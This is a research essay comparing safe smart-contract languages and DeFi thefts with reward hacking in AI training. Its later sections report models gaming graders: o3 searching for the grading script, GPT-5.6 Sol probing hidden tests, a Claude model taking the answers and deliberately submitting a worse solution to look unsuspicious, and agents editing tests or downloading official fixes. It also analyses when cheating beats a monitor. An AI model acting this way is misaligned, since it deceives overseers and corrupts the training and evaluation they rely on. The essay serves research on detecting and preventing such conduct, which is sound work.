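*Safer Smart Contract Programming with Scilla* (Sergey, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2019) describes Scilla, a language for the Zilliqa blockchain. Scilla divides each contract into transitions, functions that respond to incoming messages. A transition can change the contract's own records, but it can't call another contract while it runs. Instead, it can prepare messages, which the network delivers after the transition finishes.

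The main part of the same faucet looks like this in Scilla:

```
transition Claim ()
  seen <- exists claimed[_sender];
  match seen with
  | True =>
  | False =>
    yes = True;
    claimed[_sender] := yes;
    one = Uint128 1;
    msg = {_tag: ""; _recipient: _sender; _amount: one};
    msgs = one_msg msg;
    send msgs
  end
end
```

The order of the lines matters less than in Solidity. If the programmer had put `send` before the line that records the claim, the payment would still go out only after both lines had run, so The DAO's mistake would have been harmless here.

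*Scilla* (2018) describes an earlier design that let a contract call another and then resume. Sergey and colleagues dropped this feature after they wrote tokens, auctions, wallets and other common contracts and found that none needed it.

Scilla has no general loops or recursion. Programmers can only repeat a step once for each entry in a list, or a given number of times. Every transition therefore stops, and an analyzer can usually express its gas use as a formula. Applying a function to each entry in a list, for example, costs

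5a + ab + 11,

where a is the length of the list and b is the cost of handling one entry. With 20 entries at 8 units each, the total is 271.

The analyzer cannot handle costs that grow in more complicated ways, as they do when sorting a list. Sergey and colleagues had not proved that the analyzer's formulas are always upper limits. A contract can also still loop by sending messages to itself. Zilliqa stops such loops by limiting the length of a chain of messages, so halting depends partly on the network, as it does on Ethereum.

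Another analyzer works out which of a contract's values represent money and flags places where the code mixes them with other values. It caught a mistake in the researchers' own crowdfunding contract, where a programmer had replaced a message that carried money with a notification that carried none. Running both analyzers on 16 contracts from Zilliqa's developer community revealed wasteful copying and functions that failed to accept a payment or tried to accept it twice. Scilla's type checker had allowed all these mistakes.

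### Michelson

Michelson is the language that the Tezos blockchain runs. Programmers usually write in another language and compile to it. Its instructions take values from the top of a stack and put results back. The faucet, in full, is:

```
parameter unit;
storage (set address);
code { CDR;
       DUP; SENDER; MEM; IF { FAIL } {};
       PUSH bool True; SENDER; UPDATE;
       SENDER; CONTRACT unit; ASSERT_SOME;
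       PUSH mutez 1; UNIT; TRANSFER_TOKENS;
       NIL operation; SWAP; CONS; PAIR }
```

The fourth line fails if the sender has claimed before, and the fifth records the claim. The last three lines prepare a payment and return it along with the new records. As in Scilla, the network makes the payment after the code finishes. Later versions of Michelson let a running contract read from another contract but not change it.

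Michelson does not forbid open-ended loops. This line is valid and runs until the gas is gone:

```
PUSH bool True; LOOP { PUSH bool True }
```

Michelson's integers can be any size, so the language could carry out any computation if gas were unlimited. Whether a program halts would then be undecidable, as it is for Solidity, so it is inaccurate to call Michelson "decidable".

Michelson's designers relied on strict types instead. Before accepting a contract, the network works out the type of every value on the stack at each step, and rejects code that would, for example, add a number to an address. Researchers have also written Mi-Cho-Coq, a precise description of Michelson for the proof assistant Coq, which lets them write computer-checked proofs about contracts. But a stack makes other kinds of analysis harder. *Slither* (2019), the paper on the bug-finding tool of the same name, rates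 Michelson less suitable for automatic analysis than the tool's own internal format.

| | Clarity | Scilla | Michelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended loops | No | Only through messages | Yes |
| Calls to other contracts during execution | Yes, but not in a circle | No | Only to read |
| What an analyst can calculate before a call | Maximum cost | A cost formula, in most cases | Types of all values |

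### ALEX and Dexter

ALEX, an exchange on Stacks, has lost money twice. According to Protos' *Bitcoin DeFi project ALEX exploited again, aBTC depegs*, thieves took $4.3 million from its bridge to BNB Chain in May 2024, and the security firm CertiK suspected a stolen private key. A contract language cannot prevent the theft of a private key, however restricted the language is.

The second theft, on 6 June 2025, exploited ALEX's Clarity code. Rekt's *AlexLab* describes how the attacker did it:

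1. They wrote a token contract whose transfer function was designed to take other tokens.
2. They opened a trading pool for the token using ALEX's self-listing feature. This automatically added the token to the list that ALEX's vault trusted.
3. They changed a setting that activated the malicious transfer function.
4. They made a trade. ALEX called the token's transfer function inside `as-contract`, so the function ran with the vault's authority and sent the vault's holdings to the attacker.

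ALEX put the loss at $8.4 million, while Rekt counted $16.18 million. Most of the difference comes from two tokens that ALEX left out, aBTC and its own ALEX token, which Rekt valued at a combined $7.55 million.

ALEX blamed Stacks, saying that contracts there could not reliably detect failed transactions. The attacker had used a failed transaction to get the token past the listing checks. The Stacks Foundation replied in its *Statement Regarding ALEX Incident on June 6th, 2025* (2025) that the function ALEX used shows only that a transaction is in a block, not that it succeeded. Halborn instead attributes the theft to weak access controls in the vault. These explanations are compatible, because the failed transaction got the token listed and `as-contract` then gave the token access to the money.

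In November 2021, OpenIntents' *Protecting escrows* warned that a contract that calls an unknown token inside `as-contract` lets that token move anything the contract owns. The exchange Catamaran Swaps had the same pattern in its code and disabled the affected trades.

Accounts differ on whether auditors had a chance to catch the flaw at ALEX. Rekt reports that two audits in May 2025 covered only a future product. A statement from ALEX, reposted by LunarCrush, says the audit firm CoinFabrik had reviewed the self-listing feature in February.

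Clarity's restrictions did not prevent the theft, because the attacker did not need a loop, recursion or a call back into ALEX. Stacks also lets users set conditions that cancel a transaction if the wrong assets move, but these gave no protection here because the attacker was the user who would have set them.

A different rule could have prevented the theft, and Stacks has since added one. *Clarity 4 Proposal* introduced functions that let a contract list the assets a piece of code may move. If a contract allows a transfer of 100 units of one token and the code moves anything else, the network undoes the changes. The proposal also lets a contract check that another contract's code matches an approved template. Stacks Foundation's *SIP-033 Update* (2025), published four months after the theft, says both features were especially important to ALEX for its next product. The features don't repair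 contracts already on the chain, and developers can still choose an older version of Clarity for new ones.

In early 2021, developers found a serious flaw in Dexter, an exchange on Tezos, and announced it before anyone had used it to steal deposits. Dexter's contract had passed the type checks of Michelson, Tezos's contract language. Those checks ensure that a value used as an amount of currency has the right type, but not that the amount is correct. Developers also need formal verification to rule out flaws in an exchange's own rules.

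### Solidity and Move compared

Facebook's Libra project created the language Move, which the blockchains Aptos and Sui now use. Move allows loops, and its main restriction is on assets, which a program can move but can't copy or accidentally lose.

In a bank contract written in Solidity, a customer's credit is a number in a table, and the programmer has to keep it in line with the money the bank holds. Balancer's pools lost money in 2020 because they recorded a token that had never arrived. In Move, the table can hold the coins themselves, so the credits can't add up to more than the bank has.

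Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini (2025), in *Formal verification in Solidity and Move*, tested how much this helps. They wrote three contracts in both languages, keeping the versions as similar as possible: a bank, a vault with a waiting period for withdrawals, and a bet on a future price. They then tried to verify 66 properties, using the Certora Prover for Solidity and the Move Prover for the Aptos version of Move. Some of the differences were:

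| Property | Solidity with Certora | Move with the Move Prover |
|---|---|---|
| The bank holds at least as much as it owes | Hard to verify | Always true |
| The vault's owner can complete a withdrawal after the wait | False, because a recipient contract can refuse the money | True |
| A bet fails to pay if the price is too low | Provable only if the user supplies the price oracle's code | The tool already knows which code will run |
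| Two withdrawals have the same effect as one for the total | Can express | Cannot express |
| A stored key never changes, even briefly during a call | Can check | Cannot check in general |
| The bet's balance eventually reaches zero | Cannot express | Cannot express |

Bartoletti and colleagues conclude that Move is better suited to verification, although Certora's tool can express more kinds of property. They believe developers could add most of the missing features to the Move Prover, which would leave Move with the advantage. But the contracts they studied were small, and none was a working exchange or lender. The researchers also say both tools may be unable to handle the economic properties of DeFi services, which many attackers exploit.

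### Cetus

Cetus, an exchange on Sui written in Move, lost $223 million in May 2025, which Beyer ranks as the year's largest DeFi theft. The attacker asked for an enormous share of a pool. When Cetus's contract calculated how many tokens to charge, the calculation overflowed and returned a single unit of the token. The attacker paid that unit, then exchanged the share for real tokens.

Move stops a transaction if an addition or multiplication produces a number too large to store. But Cetus multiplied by shifting a number's binary digits to the left, and Move's shift operation silently drops digits that don't fit. Cetus used a function to check for this first, but the function compared the number with the wrong limit.

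The same error is easier to follow in decimal. Suppose a computer stores eight digits and multiplies by 100 by shifting a number two places to the left. The check should reject any number from 1,000,000 up, because the shift would lose digits. Cetus's check was like one that rejected only numbers above 99,000,000. With that check, 1,000,001 would pass, and the result would be 100 instead of 100,000,100.

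Move's protection for assets worked, since nobody copied a coin, but the contract charged too few coins. A different language could have prevented this fault. The 2019 version of Scilla had no shift operation for numbers, so the programmer would have had to multiply, and Scilla stops when a multiplication overflows. In Michelson, the integer would have grown to hold the full result. Clarity might not have helped, because its shift operation is designed to ignore overflow, even though Stacks' documentation says that overflow of any kind aborts a transaction.

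### What the restrictions cost

Sergey and colleagues found that Scilla could express all the common types of contract in 2019, and that its code was less than 2.5 times the size of equivalent Solidity. The restrictions matter more for services that have to call contracts written after their own, such as an exchange that lists any token, because an analyst can't examine those contracts in advance. Clarity allows such calls if the caller supplies the other contract as an input, and ALEX lost its money through such a call.

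Developers can protect a Clarity contract by making it accept calls only from users, not from other contracts, but then other developers can't build on it. In *Composability vs. Security*, a post on the Stacks forum, a developer complains that supporting another type of collateral on top of such contracts means deploying a second copy of the same code and paying for another audit.

Most developers have stayed with Solidity. Beyer finds that Solidity and other code for Ethereum-compatible chains accounted for 79% to 84% of audit findings each year. Move's share was only 4% in early 2026, up from no more than 1% in earlier years. Audit findings are a rough measure of use, because a safer language should produce fewer of them. Zilliqa itself began supporting Ethereum contracts in 2023.

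Restricted languages are used so little that it is hard to tell whether they are safer. A chain that holds little money attracts fewer attackers, so it can have few thefts even if its contracts are no safer. CertiK's *Clarity* put losses on Stacks at just over $2 million, about half of it from an attack on the lender Zest in April 2024. By Rekt's count, the 2025 theft from ALEX was about eight times that total. A fair comparison would need similar services that are written in different languages and hold similar amounts of money.

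AI has also weakened one argument for restricted languages, that unrestricted code is too hard to verify. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's agents verified 35 ordinary Ethereum contracts, none of which had to be changed. But these proofs do not bound how much gas a call uses. A payout like GovernMental's could pass because it would work with enough gas, even though it would need more than any block on the real network allows. Clarity's cost limits would reveal that problem before anyone deposited money.

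## How far attackers resemble reward-maximizing learning agents

In July 2016, less than three weeks after the attack on The DAO, Buterin published an essay arguing that designers of blockchain incentives and AI safety researchers had the same problem. Both were trying to control something complex and smart with a "very simple and dumb system whose properties once created are inflexible".

His AI example was a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer. It might kill everyone, because that would eliminate cancer. If its designers ruled that out, it might freeze everyone instead. His blockchain example was The DAO, whose code allowed a use of the split function that its developers hadn't intended.

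Buterin thought formal proofs might rule out simple bugs in a reward function that make an unintended action look extremely valuable. Suppose a reward function gives a racing program 100 divided by its time in seconds. If a faulty timer records a thousandth of a second, the program receives a reward of 100,000. Designers who tried to prove that the reward never exceeds 10 would fail and discover the fault. Such a proof would not stop coding models from looking up the official fix, because that exploits a bad rule rather than a bug.

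Restated in steps, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Smart contracts and reward functions are both fixed code that pays out under set conditions.
2. Both face something that maximizes the payout.
3. With enough search, it will find any gap between the code and its designers' intentions.
4. The ways in which contracts have failed therefore show how reward functions will fail.

### Fixed code and code that people can revise

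One commenter on the essay objected that nothing forces AI developers to use an objective they can't change. Another replied that the "simple and dumb system" meant human beings, compared with a superintelligence. Buterin's comparison supports the reply, since he described AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000. But people can change their minds and their rules, so under this reading the system lacks the inflexibility that made contracts a good comparison.

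Nobody can change the contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from, even to repair them. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that a piece of cryptography the service uses was no longer safe. White reports that the foundation told users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks, without panicking or rushing. The contracts held about $491 million, and two other privacy services that rely on the same cryptography held about $96 million combined. Hydration's managers had more control, and on 3 December they paused their network after an attacker forged a price.

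Developers have even more control over reward code, because they can stop a training run, rewrite the reward and start again. Rosu and Wang did this in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where they trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit other models for hidden bad behavior. Their first reward scored how concerning the findings were, and their second was a pass or fail on models in which they had planted something to find. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

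Rosu and Wang then had a judge model compare two investigations of the same target. To discourage false alarms, they included some targets with nothing hidden. The auditor trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The developers of an exchange might have lost their customers' deposits twice before reaching a design that worked.

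The first premise therefore holds only within a training run. It also does not cover rewards like Rosu and Wang's, which depend on the output of a judge model that nobody can read line by line, as an analyst can read a contract.

### What training reinforces

An attacker wants the money and needs to succeed only once, while a training algorithm, which has no such aim, samples attempts at a task, scores them, and makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. One common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt in the group fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them.

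Biologists use the Price equation to describe natural selection, and it applies here too. Let p(a) be the probability that a model takes action a. Let t(a) be 1 if the action shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(a) be the factor by which a round of training multiplies p(a). The trait's frequency is the average of t before the round and the average of w · t after it. Since the probabilities still add up to 1, the average of w is 1, so the change in frequency is

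average(w · t) − average(w) · average(t) = Cov(w, t).

If 2% of attempts involve looking for hidden tests, and training makes those attempts 1.5 times as likely, their share rises to 3%. If no attempts involve looking for hidden tests, the covariance is zero and their share stays at zero.

Training can make a trait more common even when the trait has no effect on reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which reward depended only on an action's quality. Such a trait spread if it tended to occur in high-quality actions and declined if it tended to occur in poor ones.

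A short training run may not include an exploit that the model almost never tries. Suppose a model reads the hidden tests in one attempt out of 10,000. A run of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including at least one such attempt, while a run of 100,000 would average about ten. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training language models, argues that if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens behavior a model already has, the reward determines which behavior it sharpens. The book leaves open whether very long training can also add new behavior.

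*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a direct test on models that had learned a game from written examples. In the game, a familiar tool, a key, usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When one in 23 decisions in the examples was a switch, models learned to switch in 9 out of 10 training runs with small groups, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the examples contained too few switches, training strengthened the habit of using the key, and the models ended up worse than if they had not been trained.

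In one run, a surprising exception, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points, presumably because it had learned to switch under the other rules. The simple calculation above assumes that an action's probability stays the same if the action is never sampled, but a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations. An agent could therefore learn to cheat in one training environment and then cheat in another where it had never tried.

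### Who searches, and where

Attackers can rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain, but an agent in training usually practices in the same environment where its attempts are scored. The training algorithm makes failed attempts less likely, so if an exploit works only once in fifty tries, the agent may stop trying it before it succeeds.

Exploits with many steps are especially hard to find by accident, because the early steps often earn nothing. But a language model can read the code and work out the steps, as agents did with the contracts in SCONE-bench. The code it reads can include the tests used to score the model.

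A coding agent can also rehearse to some extent. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation group METR tested it on programming tasks with hidden tests. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the tests contained. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

Even attackers who can rehearse don't find every gap. Balancer's rounding error went unexploited for years while the pools held many millions of dollars. People also have no reason to attack a contract that holds no money, so how much they search for gaps depends on the deposits. How much a learning agent searches depends on the number of training attempts, so it searches an unimportant test as much as an important one if developers run both equally often.

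The law keeps some people from using an exploit they have found, and others return most of the money in exchange for a bounty. In training, developers can use a monitor that looks for cheating and lowers the reward when it finds some. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability q and earns 1. Cheating also earns 1, unless the monitor catches it, which happens with probability d, in which case it earns 0. Cheating pays better whenever

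1 − d > q.

A monitor that catches more than 10% of cheating is enough if the model can solve 90% of the tasks honestly, but it has to catch more than 95% if the model can solve only 5%. Gui's coding models searched for existing fixes mostly on the hardest problems, which fits this calculation.

The chance of detection can also fall during training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) warns that a penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Airdrop farmers adapted similarly when projects started looking for clusters of 20 or more accounts. The farmers had to guess what the projects were looking for, whereas training favors undetected cheating even if the model has no information about the monitor.

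### Models that reason about their grader

Some models do detect that they are being scored. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examines the written reasoning of the company's o3 model during capabilities training, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how a task was scored or monitored, and it searched its environment for a "grader", the program or model that assigns the score. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which it recognized that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the training included no alignment tasks.

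Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training over the same period, so rewards for cheating probably don't explain the change. The habit of thinking about what hidden tests might check may have spread because it also helps with honest work, since a programmer who does this will write more careful code.

Later training removed only some of this reasoning. In one test, the model had an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. It reasoned about scoring or oversight in 62.1% of attempts before alignment training and 58.3% in the released version. In another test, which tempted it to falsify records, the share of attempts with such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model's motives improved or it stopped writing them down. A model trained on a bad reward may keep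 some of what it learned even after developers replace the reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures models' behavior because their written reasoning is an unreliable guide. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model trying to please the grader and one trying to help the user act alike when the grader rewards what the user wants, so the experiment had to use cases where the two conflict.

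Højmark and colleagues took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a particular coding style, f, and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

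gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when the users prefer it).

The gap ranges from −100 percentage points for a model that always follows the users to 100 for one that always follows the grader. For style, the researchers used harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. They also ran the experiment with the company's leadership or a fictional European law in place of the users.

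The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during o3's capabilities training, while preferences among the other parties changed much less. Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it could not finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
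|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version became far more honest when it believed the grader rewards honesty, but believing that the grader rewards finishing did not make it less honest, since it had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. That is worrying in a different way, because such a model could stop being honest once it thinks nobody is grading it.

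Reward-seeking and cheating seem to go together, though a model can do either without the other. For example, it can cheat by skipping difficult tests out of habit. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, which raised its gap from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, adds that the gap grew much less in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had learned to reward-hack less strongly.

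The trend in o3 may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a weaker model and probably went through much less reinforcement learning. That might explain the difference, but so might something peculiar to o3.

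Other evidence comes from models caught looking for the answers or the grading script. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 versions opened the grading script or searched for it in up to a third of attempts at some tests. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Kelp DAO attackers took a similar precaution by having the tampered servers keep returning correct data to the monitoring tools.

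Researchers have also found internal signs of grader awareness in models that didn't mention a grader. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the task nor the model's reasoning had mentioned a grader. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. When researchers weakened Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, so the representation was apparently helping it earn reward.

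### Why varied training could produce reward-seeking

Developers train models on many different tasks, partly so that no single trick works everywhere. This variety may make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a training run rewards 10,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced up to 1,000 times if there are 10 environments, but at most 10 times if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so that strategy can be reinforced up to 10,000 times in either case.

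*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. In this model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it is at the start, and the required variety follows a simple power law. The result depends on the toy model's assumptions and doesn't show how much variety a real model would need.

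If the prediction is right, the difference between a deliberate attacker and an agent that finds an exploit by accident will keep shrinking as developers add training environments. DeFi has no good parallel, because using more exchanges doesn't lead people to steal.

### Matching the failures

The main kinds of contract failure have counterparts in training, but each comparison breaks down somewhere:

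| Contract failure | Counterpart in training | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| A bug, as at The DAO | Reward code that pays twice for one success | Developers can correct it before the next run |
| A manipulated price, as at bZx | An agent changes a file that the grader reads | The agent may do it by accident and then repeat it |
| Stolen keys, as at Ronin | Reward tampering | Changing the score may have no effect on training |
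| Farming, as on LooksRare | Proxy gaming | The agent pays no fees |

Reward tampering means changing the score, or the program that calculates it, instead of earning the score. It doesn't require a flaw in the reward function, just as a thief with a private key doesn't need a flaw in the contract. But the key gives the thief the money directly, while an agent that edits a log of its scores gains from training only if the algorithm uses the edited number. Attacks on people and their keys caused about half the losses in Beyer's data, which is a reason to protect the machines around a reward function as well as its formula.

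Farming resembles specification gaming, also called proxy gaming, more closely than any other exploit does. But wash traders stop once fees exceed the reward, while an agent will keep repeating a trick that carries no penalty for as long as its score goes up.

Farming, like reward hacking, is also hard to notice, because farmed volume looks like popularity just as an inflated reward looks like learning. Depositors usually do notice when a contract is drained. Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks throughout training but learns to cheat on three-quarters of the rest. Its score rises from 60% to 90%, so its developers see a large improvement even though it solves no more tasks than before.

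The frequency of each exploit method is much harder to apply to learning agents, because it depended on where the money was, whom the police could catch and which contracts nobody could repair. None of these factors affects training in the same way. The record of contract exploits is therefore more useful as a list of possible faults in reward code than as a forecast of which faults will be common.

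### What the attacker keeps

Attackers keep what they steal and can spend it on the next attack. A reward-seeking model that cares only about its score on its current task has no such stake in the future. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such models are easier to defend against than an AI with a lasting ambition, because different copies generally don't share a goal and developers could satisfy many of these models at modest cost. Hydration tried something similar by offering its attacker 10% of the stolen money. Redwood Research still expects an enormous risk that people will lose control of such models if the models become vastly more capable than people.

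Cryptocurrency could make it easier for an AI with longer-term aims to keep its gains. Another commenter on Buterin's essay pointed out that a program can hold and spend cryptocurrency without an identity document or a bank account.

Copies of a model share their training, even if they don't share a goal, so if a model learns to exploit graders during training, every copy its developers release has the same habit. A thief who exploits one contract has to find a new flaw to exploit another, unless the second contract's developers copied the code from the first.

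## Applying the lessons to reward code

An auditor can read a reward program as they would a smart contract, by looking for the behavior that earns the most. The program below is for a cleaning robot that should clear an office of litter and dust and end its shift near its charging dock. After every move the robot makes, the program compares the situation before and after the move.

```
def reward(before, after):
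    r = 0
    if after.steps_to_dock < before.steps_to_dock:
        r = r + 1                      # one step nearer the dock
    if after.litter_held > before.litter_held:
        r = r + 3                      # one more piece of litter
    r = r + before.dust - after.dust   # fall in the dust reading
    return r
```

The dust reading comes from a sensor on the floor.

### Auditing the program

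The program gives the robot points even when it makes no progress. A step away from the dock loses no points and the step back earns 1, so 1,000 steps back and forth earn 500. Dropping a piece of litter and picking it up again earns 3 points each time. A robot that collects four pieces, lowers the dust reading by 20 and drives ten steps straight to the dock earns only 42.

Both loops are impossible if the program satisfies one property. When a series of moves returns the robot, the litter and the dust to their starting state, the total reward must not be above zero. After the Balancer attack, Certora named a matching round-trip property, which says that nobody may gain from swapping one token for another and back. Here the state of the room replaces the trader's tokens, and reward replaces profit. A solver could find the two-move violation without anyone suggesting an attack. Subtracting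 1 for each step away from the dock and 3 for each dropped piece of litter repairs the program.

The dust term already has the property, because the robot loses points again when the reading rises. But the robot can manipulate the reading by parking on the sensor, which takes much less work than cleaning the floor. If parking there lowers the reading from 20 to 0, the robot earns 20 points in a few moves, and it keeps them if the shift ends before it drives off. The second bZx attacker profited in a similar way, by never repaying the loan.

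Suppose the designers fix both faults. The robot is ten steps from the dock and has power for eight more actions. It can clean the corner it is in, which lowers the dust reading by 10, or drive six steps toward the dock and collect two pieces of litter on the way. The designers want it to clean the corner.

| Terms in the program | Clean the corner | Drive toward the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | 10 | 0 |
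| Dust and steps | 10 | 6 |
| Dust and litter | 10 | 6 |
| All three | 10 | 12 |

Either bonus alone leaves cleaning as the best plan, but together they make the robot stop cleaning. A check for loops with a positive total reward would miss this because rewards around a loop add up. If no single term gives a loop a positive total, their sum doesn't either. Bonuses that don't change the best plan separately can change it together, so designers have to test the whole program.

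### Potential-based shaping

Designers add bonuses like the one for steps because a reward that comes only at the end gives a learning agent little guidance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that guides an agent without changing which behavior is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra

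γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the extra rewards around any loop cancel because each potential is added once and subtracted once.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, uses an example with four places in a row. Each move between them costs 1, and the final move to the goal earns 100. A naive bonus pays 3 for each move in the right direction. The alternative gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9. Starting from the first place:

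| | No bonus | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 100 round trips, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The potential-based bonus adds 9 to every route that reaches the goal, so it doesn't change their ranking. With the naive bonus, an agent can do better by never reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

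With discounting, a loop can earn extra reward, but the theorem still holds. If the cleaning robot's potential is minus its distance from the dock and the discount factor γ is 0.9, standing still ten steps away earns an extra 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per move. Discounted, these rewards add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Driving to the dock and staying there also earns exactly 10 in extra reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, explains that the theorem guarantees the same total extra reward for every policy from a given starting state.

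Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states, except one that rescales the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment.

### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee can fail when training episodes end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, an agent coming from a state with a potential of 0 gets 110 for reaching the first and 1,000 for reaching the second, so it scores higher by choosing the state with no reward of its own. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

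Setting the final potential to zero would also fix the conflict between the robot's bonuses. The corrected step bonus is potential-based, but the battery runs out at a different distance from the dock in each plan, so the final potentials differ. If the final potential is zero, both plans earn 10 from the step bonus, and cleaning the corner scores higher, 20 to 16.

The theorem doesn't rule out exploits of the main reward, so parking on the sensor would still earn 20 points. The designers can't solve this by turning the dust reading into a potential, because the total reward from it would then be the same whatever the robot did, and the robot would have no reason to clean.

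The theorem also does not promise that training will find the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robot training has used simpler bonuses that lack the theorem's guarantee. Reward programs written by AI often lack it too. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) says the theorem does not cover Eureka and Text2Reward, two systems in which language models write reward functions. Giving a bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that even a one-time bonus can change which behavior the agent prefers.

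### Properties written separately from the code

Experience with smart contracts supports writing down what must never happen, though Balancer's proofs missed the rounding error because nobody had specified the right property. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Avalon-M1* while training a language model in 147 environments. They audited the environments every one to three days and merged 305 fixes. They required that trivial behavior, such as always giving the same answer, score about zero. In a task to write a graphics driver, 93% of the visible compilation tests expected the program to fail. A driver that rejected everything accounted for about 80% of each of the top three scores, which were roughly twice the best honest score.

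The agent should not write the properties itself. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model when a formal verifier confirmed that its specifications matched a program, and the model wrote specifications so weak that they passed trivially.

Formal methods can also find faults before training. Gu (2024) used them in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* to reveal bugs involving sensor accuracy and the size of learning steps. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have both proved a round-trip property for reward code and measured the effect on a trained model.

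### The cost of moving an input

Lenders can calculate how much money it takes to move a pool's price. For reward code, the equivalent would be the number of actions an agent must take to change an input, plus the reward it gives up while taking them. This equivalence is an inference from the smart contract record, and no 2025 or 2026 study appears to have calculated such a measure.

Researchers have tried to block agents' access to the inputs of reward code. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that before defenses were added, coding agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5%. It now withholds the tests until grading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each solution in a separate environment, so an agent can't tamper with the grader directly.

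Blocking one shortcut can lead agents to use another. After Zarov and colleagues removed later fixes from the history of one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or the official fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

### Caps and delays

The DAO's waiting period made a rescue possible, and a limit on hourly payouts would have reduced Kelp's loss. Developers who train an agent have less need for time to carry out a rescue, but they can use a delay to check a result before rewarding it. At Beam, a second model examines solutions that pass the tests, and those it classifies as successful hacks get no reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested a related method that uses audits of some responses to correct the training. The method reduced hacking and raised correctness in a simple decision problem, and it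 reversed a fall in correctness in a language model.

Some training environments had a fault much like The DAO's, because an agent could resubmit a graded answer and have it graded again. Zarov and colleagues added a lock to their shared software, and 48 environments adopted it.

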